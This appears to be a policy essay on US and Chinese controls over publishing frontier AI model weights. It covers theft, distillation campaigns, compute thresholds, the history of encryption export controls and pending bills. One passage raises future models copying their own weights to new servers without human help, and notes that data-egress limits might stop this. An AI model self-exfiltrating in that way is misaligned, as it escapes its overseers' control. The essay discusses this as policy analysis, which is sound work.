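If Chinese releases limit what American withholding can achieve, one response is to bar them from the United States. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology. The 2026 debate has been partly about whether the federal review of new models should cover open weights, as MacCarthy wants, and partly about pressure on the Chinese companies. In October, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry objected to such pressure.

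An export blacklist limits what Americans may send to a company, but they can still download the weights it publishes. BIS blacklisted Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, in January 2025, and Zhipu has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. To keep such weights out, the government would need a rule against distributing or using them in the United States.

One argument for such a rule is that some open models have weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Users can remove an open model's safety training, but they don't need to if the model already complies. A ban might also protect American developers that withhold their weights. They would be less tempted to publish if their customers could not switch to a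 free Chinese model.

Keeping Americans' data out of China is a weaker reason to ban weights. A Chinese app sends what users type to its operator, but a downloaded model can run on an American company's own servers without sending anything abroad. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied mainly on the danger of data collection, so the decision would do less to support a ban on weights.

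The strongest argument against a ban is that it would do little to stop attackers. A criminal group in another country can download GLM-5.3 from a Chinese site and use it against an American hospital. An American criminal can do the same and is unlikely to obey an import rule. The hospital's security team, which does obey the law, could no longer study the model the attackers use.

Businesses would also lose a cheap product. Developers around the world have turned to Chinese models as a less expensive alternative to American ones, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global*. Americans who need an open model would be left with Meta's Muse Spark Open and other models from outside China. They might switch to hosted models, but a company that cannot send its records to an outside provider may not be able to.

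The government could enforce part of a ban. Platforms such as Hugging Face and the large cloud providers would probably comply. Most American businesses would too, since they have lawyers and auditors. But the weights would remain on foreign sites, and Americans already have many copies.

A ban would be harder to enforce against altered versions. A startup could fine-tune Kimi, give it an American name and sell access to it. Lawmakers would have to decide how much further training turns a Chinese model into a new one, and investigators would need a reliable way to recognize the original. The ban could greatly reduce commercial use of Chinese models while doing almost nothing to stop the most determined misuse. It would therefore work better as industrial policy than as a way to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

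### Could parallel controls become mutual restraint?

An agreement with China could do more than a ban, because it would apply before anyone could download the weights. In the earlier example of ten developers, a US law that covers seven of them leaves a 14% chance that at least one of the other three wrongly publishes a harmful model. If two of those three are Chinese and China adopts and enforces the same law, only one developer remains uncovered, and the chance falls to 5%.

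Both governments' existing controls restrict transfers but allow publication, so a company in either country could have followed its own government's rules and still released even the most dangerous model. Together, such controls would make private deals harder but would not change the lag.

Some signs suggest that China might consider more. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, begun in June 2026, about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft is much closer to light registration, but officials were at least willing to discuss keeping models in the country. The commerce ministry's spokesperson also called for talks with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control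 of it.

China would give up more than the United States under a general ban on publication. The leading American companies already keep their best weights private and make money from hosted access, while Chinese companies have used open releases to win users abroad. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source. Beijing would probably want something in return for a ban, most obviously access to American chips. Chinese companies would lose much less under a narrow agreement on models that give substantial help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

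Each government could easily see whether the other was keeping to an agreement on publication, because an open release is public. Many arms agreements lack this advantage. But the first violation could not be undone, and neither side could check for private transfers as easily. They would also need to agree on pre-release tests, and each might hesitate to show the other exactly what its models can do.

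Chinese open models reach a given level months after American hosted ones, so American testers can often identify a dangerous ability before any Chinese company is ready to publish a model that has it. They could warn their Chinese counterparts without handing over the American model. Under China's draft, officials could act on the warning when deciding whether to license a model's first release. The United States has no equivalent. BIS never required a license for publication, and it deleted its control on private transfers of weights about a month after China proposed its own.

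## How else could a withheld model's capabilities spread?

Even if the United States and China both stopped their developers from publishing dangerous models, others could still get a withheld model's capabilities by stealing its weights, training their own model on its answers, or waiting until better methods made an equally capable model cheap to train. A law that keeps weights private can delay theft if it also sets security standards. It barely affects training on a hosted model's answers, and it only slightly slows the fall in training costs.

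### Theft of the weights

An export license binds the company that applies for it. BIS could refuse to let a developer store weights in Norway until the data center there was well guarded, and it could fine a developer that neglected security. An intruder who copies the weights abroad also violates export law, but the law will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

Insiders are easier to deter because the police can usually reach them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors brought that case before any export control on weights existed, so such a control would add little to the threat of prosecution insiders already face. It can, however, require developers to make theft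 difficult. The January 2025 rule did this for copies stored abroad but not for those in the United States, and BIS has since repealed it.

The usual yardstick for that kind of duty comes from the research organization RAND. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could withstand. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, explains three of them:

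- **Level 1** protects against amateurs.
- **Level 3** protects against cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **Level 5** protects a developer that a foreign state has made a priority target.

A developer at level 3 could reasonably hope to stop a criminal gang but not a major intelligence agency. The researchers identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A law that imposed strict protections against a few of these attacks could still leave the weights exposed to the others.

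Much of the follow-up work since 2024 has dealt with the highest security level, SL5. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets requirements for AI data centers. It aims only for defenses that could "plausibly" stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable attackers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, calls for a national effort to reach that level and warns that AI will increasingly help less skilled attackers. A developer whose defenses stay the same may therefore become less secure every year.

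Outsiders can't easily tell which level a leading developer has reached. The speaker in *Security* said this was not publicly stated and could offer only a personal estimate. Unless developers tell the government privately, officials don't know whether a withheld model is safe from a criminal gang, let alone a foreign state.

Weights are also hard to guard because a developer needs many copies of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, but a thief could run the finished model on only a few. If the thief shared the file with a small group, the authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further, but they could not be sure they had found every copy,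 because nobody knows how to verify that someone has deleted a model.

Barnett also considers future models that might copy their own weights to new servers without human help. A license condition can't deter a model, but some measures that make theft harder, such as limits on how fast data can leave a data center, might also prevent this kind of copying.

Even imperfect security is worth having, because the weights need protection mainly until an equally capable model is free to download. Suppose thieves have a 20% chance of getting a model's weights in a given year. If open models lag by seven months, the chance that thieves get the weights in that time is 1 − 0.8^(7/12), or about 12%. A thief working for a government would probably keep the weights secret, so the theft would help one state without giving the model to every criminal group.

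A duty to withhold weights makes them more attractive to thieves, since nobody needs to steal a file that is free online. A law that imposes this duty without requiring security could therefore make theft more likely. The public is still safer from the model than if its weights were published, because a thief might fail. A law that also sets strong security standards, including for copies in the United States, could delay theft considerably.

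### What distillation transfers

Distillation trains a new model on a hosted model's answers, so it requires no break-in. Developers regularly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much compute to train.

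The student model learns only what the answers reveal, so distillation copies a model less completely than theft does. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that the foreign copies did not have the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The student's developer also needs chips and a reasonably capable model to start from.

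The abilities that do transfer may still be dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, from the company's own research, that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the answers contain little about those subjects. This is probably because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. A host that blocks every question about weapons can therefore still pass on some of the ability it wants to keep from attackers.

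The host's safeguards don't transfer, so the student's developer decides whether to add any.

### The 2026 allegations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that others had tried to distill their models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

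By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and reporting much larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

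The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly resold access to American models through a shell company.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named six companies, including StepFun, which was not among Anthropic's seven. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but that they presented no direct evidence that it had directed them.

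The agencies also alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. If so, anyone can now download a model with some of the capabilities of a closed American one, although Anthropic never released Fable 5's own weights.

In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from partners that had seen the same activity. It also said it had matched some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not release the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely mostly on its account. It also competes with the companies it accused and supports the chip controls that its findings help to justify.

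China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. A spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That is true, but it doesn't address the allegation that the accused companies used fraudulent accounts.

Large-scale distillation probably took place, since several American developers and three government agencies reported it. It is far less certain how much it helped. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model learned, and some exchanges may have had another purpose. For example, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't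 measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

### Why a control on weights doesn't stop distillation

A control on weights doesn't apply to distillation, which means training a student model on the original model's answers, because the original's weights never leave the host's servers. The 2025 rule did not stop anyone from collecting those answers. It sometimes counted the original model's training operations toward the student's total, but this could only bring private transfers of the student's weights under control.

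Export law may apply to some of a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an answer can be controlled technology if it contains, for example, technical details of a missile guidance system. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers and found that each produced information that probably fell under the State Department's controls on defense technology in at least one category. But distillers mostly want examples of good coding and reasoning, and millions of answers about ordinary software could train a strong student model without including any controlled technology.

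Limiting access works better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. It also says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. One developer's safeguards may therefore achieve little if distillers can move to another good model.

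Hosts can also try to detect distillers, but they risk penalizing honest customers. SecureWorld reports that the September advisory recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A company that legitimately sends millions of questions could look much like a distiller, and it might never learn why its answers got worse.

The government could punish the companies involved in distillation. In April, a House committee approved a bill to publicly list those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not blacklisted any of the companies for distillation. Chip controls might also help, since Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

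Legally withholding a model's weights does not by itself prevent distillation. It may even encourage distillation slightly, because a company that cannot buy or download the weights has more reason to copy the model's answers. Publishing the weights would still be worse, since everyone would then have the complete model.

### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a model first takes C operations to train and the requirement halves every h months, an equally capable model takes C × 2^(−t/h) operations after t months.

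At the eight-month halving rate, a model that first takes 10^26 operations to train would take an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^25, two years later. A developer could then train an equally capable model and stay far below the 10^26 threshold in the January 2025 rule.

Most newer estimates show a faster fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, found that this requirement had been halving about every two months. In February 2026, after reviewing the available estimates, Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor was between 2 and 50.

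| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2.8-fold | Halving every eight months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^24 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 4 × 10^22 |

Grok-3, released in February 2025, probably took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. By Ho's best guess, an equally capable model would take about 4.6 × 10^24 operations by February 2027, roughly an eighth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4o. At that rate, an ability that first requires 5 × 10^26 operations would fall below the threshold in a little over eight months.

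A fixed threshold therefore becomes both too broad and too narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so more new models exceed 10^26 operations, including some that may be harmless. Developers can also reproduce older models' dangerous abilities with less compute than the threshold. BIS had planned to raise its threshold as open models improved, but it would have had to lower it to keep controlling the same abilities.

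### How certain is the rate?

These rates are rough, partly because developers often keep their training compute secret. They can also be very sensitive to the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless comparison could suggest a 244-million-fold improvement (5^12) in a single year, by assuming that a fivefold saving in one month continues for twelve. Ho also accepts that one of his earlier estimates may have been up to nine times too fast.

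It is also unclear who can benefit from the savings in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more at larger training scales. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one comparison, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for frontier models, a small group would save much less than a large laboratory. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, far below the 10^26 threshold, so this finding is only mildly reassuring.

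Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. Some of that data comes from other models, so distillation may be one reason training is getting cheaper. If so, hosts that got better at stopping distillation would also slow the fall in their competitors' training costs.

### Reasoning models

Training compute is an even poorer guide to the abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. It also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

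Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. A user who can afford to let it work a hundred times as long on each problem may get answers as good as a model above the threshold would give. The 2025 rule did not count the compute used to answer questions, and it is hard to see how a control on weights could, since the same file could be fairly harmless on one computer and dangerous in a large data center.

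This dependence on computing power gives governments another way to limit misuse. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute, running it that way may require large clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor. BIS's November 2026 limits on supplying computing power to Chinese companies could therefore restrict some uses that a control on weights would miss.

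### What withholding does to training costs

Keeping weights private somewhat slows the spread of cheaper training methods. Other developers can't build on the model, study it closely, or generate unlimited training data with it on their own servers. But they can still use published research and their own discoveries, and a company that can't get the weights has more reason to look for a cheaper way to train its own model.

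The techniques developers use to improve their models can also leak while the weights stay secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to these techniques. It describes 44 kinds of attack and proposes a separate set of five security levels. The techniques are harder to guard than weights because they are in people's heads as well as in code and documents, and an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

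Barnett argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be a much larger step than keeping weights private. They would affect researchers who had never handled a dangerous model, and governments would struggle to check whether other countries were imposing them too.

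## What would make a legal control last?

A legal control on weights would last longer if it were hard to repeal, but the US experience with encryption suggests this is not enough. The government restricted exports of encryption software for decades, then lifted most of the restrictions between 1996 and 2000, largely because strong products were available abroad. A control on weights faces the same pressure, although far fewer organizations can make a frontier model.

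### How the encryption controls ended

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the US government classed encryption products as munitions, so exporting them required a State Department license. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, heavily influenced licensing decisions and had an interest in keeping strong encryption out of foreign hands.

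By the early 1990s, software companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary products, and the government let them export weak versions. It measured strength by the length of the key, a string of bits. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1992 officials agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if it used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape offered one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for most of the world. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message protected by the weaker version in about eight days, using idle time on ordinary computers.

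The government then retreated in steps:

1. In November 1996, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain users' keys.
2. At the end of 1998, Commerce dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and let banks, insurers and some other foreign customers have stronger ones.
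3. In January 2000, it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. People who published encryption source code generally only had to notify the government.

Foreign products probably weakened the encryption controls the most. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. PGP, a free American program by Phil Zimmermann, also spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later printed the source code of a newer version as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a working program.

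American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and more than 250 members of the House cosponsored a bill to relax the controls. The government's preferred compromise, key escrow, had also failed. In 1993 it had proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while the government held copies of the keys. Few people wanted one, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could defeat the escrow feature.

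The lawsuits over encryption code added to the pressure to relax export controls. The White House announced the last big relaxation four months after Daniel Bernstein's 1999 court victory. But even if the government had won every case, foreigners could still have bought strong encryption elsewhere.

The limits on key length had also become outdated. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days, while companies still faced restrictions on exporting stronger encryption.

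The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of the 1990s, which intelligence agencies presumably valued. They also did lasting harm, because software makers never fully removed the export-grade encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it.

### How weights differ from encryption

Bernstein wrote his encryption program as a doctoral student, but a student could not train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of scarce chips. So only another large developer can make an equivalent foreign model, and the government can sometimes slow that developer down.

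Commercial pressure to lift a control on weights should also be weaker than it was for encryption. A foreign bank in 1998 needed the encryption software itself to protect its customers' data, but one today can use a hosted model without having its weights. This may be why the 2025 rule's chip limits drew loud protests and its control on weights drew few.

As with encryption, foreign equivalents appear, so a control on any one model's weights will soon serve little purpose. The system of controls could last much longer if it kept adding new models and dropping old ones.

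A broad control could make foreign equivalents arrive sooner. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad restrictions may push developers into other jurisdictions and leave officials knowing less about where models go. It adds that allies who find US policy protectionist or unpredictable may build their own alternatives.

Nuclear secrecy is a more encouraging precedent. Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying AI research. Since 1946, US law has made information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. This has probably lasted partly because a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are much harder to make than a copy of a document. Training a frontier model similarly requires advanced chips, but that requirement offers much less protection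 once the model's weights are out.

### Who could undo each kind of control

| Legal form | Who can undo it | What triggers it | Does it reach publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | Commerce, at any time | An official's judgment of the risk | Probably not |
| BIS rule | BIS, often without advance notice | A published test, such as 10^26 operations | Not under the current exclusion |
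| Statute | Congress, usually with the president's agreement | Whatever Congress writes | Yes, if Congress says so |
| Voluntary accord | Any company that signed it, or the White House | The terms the companies accept | Only if they promise not to publish |
| International agreement | Any government that withdraws | The terms the governments accept | Yes, if each government makes it binding at home |

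Commerce can impose a control quickly by letter, but such a control is easy to undo. Commerce lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic with another letter. A court might have overturned them before then, since Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a hosted model's answers as a release of its technology. An agency rule gives companies clearer notice, but it can also be removed quickly. BIS's repeal of the 2025 control on weights took effect the day it was published.

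A statute is the hardest legal control to repeal, though a president can decline to enforce it. The law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app took effect in January 2025, after the Supreme Court upheld it. President Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he looked for a deal. Congress could make a law on weights less dependent on the president by letting state attorneys general enforce it as well.

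How long a legal control lasts depends as much on its wording as on its form. Congress can forbid the release of dangerous weights, or it can authorize an agency to restrict them. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, describes a bill that takes the second approach, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, which would give BIS authority over exports of certain AI systems. Such a law would settle some doubts about BIS's powers, but an administration that disliked the controls could choose not to use those powers.

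The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The auditors might find that a company is about to publish something dangerous, but they could not forbid it. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open about two weeks after the signing, so the accord evidently permits open releases.

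An international agreement would cover more developers, but it wouldn't necessarily last longer. In 2019 the United States left a nuclear missile treaty with Russia without a vote in Congress. If Congress passed a law to carry out an agreement on weights, that law would remain in force even if a president withdrew from the agreement.

The United States and its allies ran CoCom, the main Cold War arrangement for export controls, without a treaty. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each country enforced them under its own laws. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom for controls on China and questions whether China's dependence on imported chip technology gives Washington as much power as advocates claim. CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, exempts software in the public domain, and China is not a member. An agreement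 not to publish dangerous weights would therefore need new terms, and at least China would have to join.

### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

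**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would test the model.

**The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organizations. It is the least prescriptive of the proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

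Hashim and colleagues do not discuss open weights separately. Posting weights online is a release in the ordinary sense of the word, so a power to block releases would reach further than any export control has. But if the law defined "release" as offering a model to customers, a laboratory that posted a file for researchers might argue that the law did not apply. If a single approval covered every form of release, a developer could get a hosted model approved, partly because of its filters, and then publish the weights without them. A law meant to keep dangerous weights private would have to require separate approval for publishing them.

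The proposals also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act would bar a developer from releasing a model without approval, whereas the SAFE AI Act would allow the release unless officials blocked it. An administration that opposed the MONITOR Act could approve every model, but it would have to take responsibility for each approval. An approval requirement is therefore harder to abandon quietly, though it is also closer to the kind of prior restraint that courts distrust.

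The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If this covered downloaded copies, a developer might decide that publishing the weights was too risky even without a ban. The Act would do less to address deliberate misuse, because a model that helps a criminal write an attack is doing what its user intended.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates, it would fall about 32-fold in those 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes these powers as targeted at a "serious and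 immediate danger". For open weights, officials would have to use the powers before publication, when the danger may still look hypothetical.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the original FRONTIER Act of July, whose sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). State laws could help controls last, because a state can keep its own rules if the federal government stops enforcing federal ones. New Jersey, for example, restricts gun-printing files, though a state law on weights would face the same free-speech questions.

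The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce new bills. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Critics of such laws often argue that the United States should not regulate AI because China will not. An essay in Lawfare calls that assumption about China false, and China's draft export controls partly support the essay because they would require a license for a first open release.

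### Export controls as a threat

Export controls already give officials a much faster tool than legislation. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports on an October interview with Michael, who is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, and responsible for the government's relationship with AI companies. Michael said export controls were an appropriate way to deal with uncooperative developers and cited past limits on encryption exports. He said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

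The best argument for his approach is speed, because legislatures and most regulators cannot respond to a newly discovered danger in two hours. A credible threat may also make formal orders unnecessary. For this reason, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions whether the government's pre-release review is really voluntary.

But encryption is an awkward precedent for this. The key-length limits applied to every exporter of similar products, while the June order applied to one developer. The government also relaxed the encryption controls when companies and foreign suppliers made them too hard to defend.

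The main objection to discretionary power is that officials can use it against firms they dislike and spare firms they favor. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already raised that suspicion about the June order. In the same October interview, Michael said that the company's return to working with the Pentagon was not up for discussion. A developer in that position could reasonably doubt that officials would judge its next model on safety alone.

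The doubts are greater when the standard is secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released its framework for reviewing models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. A published standard would let a company show that a rival's model had the same test results and stayed online, though it would not guarantee fair treatment. Companies that might be the next target also have little reason to defend a discretionary system when a new administration takes over.

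Michael was skeptical of companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals do not get there first. Such a request can be sincere, since a developer may be willing to hold back only if its competitors have to as well, but a letter to one company does not bind the others.

### Controlling chips before the weights exist

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at "chokepoints" that anyone building a dangerous model has to pass through. For open-weight models, a chokepoint has to come before publication. The government could act when a developer buys chips, trains the model, or decides whether to release the weights.

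Chips are in some ways the easiest of these to control, because they are physical objects that a regulator can count and few companies make the best ones. A limit on chips can slow a foreign developer that would ignore an American law against publishing. It also avoids the question of whether weights are speech. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends controls on chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. It expects such controls to delay China's progress and raise its costs.

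Chips can still reach people who aren't supposed to have them. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang about chips that had reached China through the company Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. BIS's new data center rule is meant to address one way around chip controls, renting computing power abroad. It applies to a single data center or several linked ones and, according to Morrison Foerster, also covers a data center that starts supplying Chinese companies after the chips have arrived.

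Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs instead of more computing power. It argues that laboratories in adversarial countries are adapting to hardware shortages, and gives DeepSeek as an example.

A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken the new limit, which is equivalent to about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that:

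1. Together, 750 chips perform about 750 × 0.4 × 10^15, or 3 × 10^17, operations per second.
2. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years.
3. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, an equally capable model would take 10^24 operations two years later, and the same chips could train it in about 39 days.

The limit therefore seriously hinders training a new frontier model, but it may do little to stop a developer from reproducing an old one. Cremean is more pessimistic. She argues that controls on AI hardware have marginal short-term benefits and may be counterproductive overall, and she expects many controls on AI software to be ineffective too.

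Chip controls cannot replace a duty not to publish weights, because an American developer that posts its weights gives foreign users a model trained on chips they could not buy. But chip controls could help that duty last. Strong foreign products were a major reason the encryption controls ended, and limiting chips could delay the release of equally capable foreign models.

### Compute or tested ability as the trigger

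Officials can easily apply a limit based on training compute before training begins, but compute is a poor guide to a model's dangers. A limit based on tested ability addresses the danger directly, but officials can apply it only after someone has trained the model and tested it well.

The law could use both the size of the training run and the results of testing. A developer that planned a large training run would have to notify the regulator and submit the finished model for testing. It would have to withhold the weights only if the tests showed that the model gave substantial help with, for example, building a biological weapon. Developers could then publish the weights of most large models after a delay.

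Testers will make mistakes. Suppose 40 models are large enough to require testing, 4 of them are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. On average, the tests would flag 3.6 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones, so about a third of the developers told to withhold their weights would have a good case for appeal. The chance of missing at least one dangerous model would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%.

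If a second, independent team with the same error rates also tests every model, and either team can flag one, the chance of missing at least one dangerous model falls to about 4%, but the number of harmless models flagged rises to about 3.5. This is probably a good trade, because the developer of a harmless model can appeal, while nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after publication. Real teams would do worse, since they tend to use similar methods and overlook the same things.

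As training requires less compute, a fixed compute threshold for testing would also start to miss models with dangerous abilities. Lowering the threshold every year would catch them but bring in many small companies and university laboratories. The regulator could give smaller models a quick, cheap screening and reserve full tests for those that did unusually well or were trained on specialized data, such as the genetic sequences of viruses.

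### When should a control end?

ECRA already gives part of the answer. Cremean explains that before controlling an emerging technology, Commerce has to consider three things: how the technology is developing in foreign countries, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. When an equally capable model is free to download, the first and third considerations weigh heavily against keeping another model's weights private.

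The law could require officials to repeat this assessment on fixed dates. Suppose that on January 1 a regulator orders a developer to withhold a model's weights for 180 days because the model is unusually good at attacking widely used software. Just before the order expires, testers give the best open-weight models the same tests that the withheld model was given.

If open models lag by four months, an open model catches up around May 1, and the order ends at the June review, about two months late. If they lag by seven months, the regulator renews the order in June, an open model catches up around August 1, and the order ends in late December, nearly five months late. Reviews every 60 days would end the order sooner but require much more testing.

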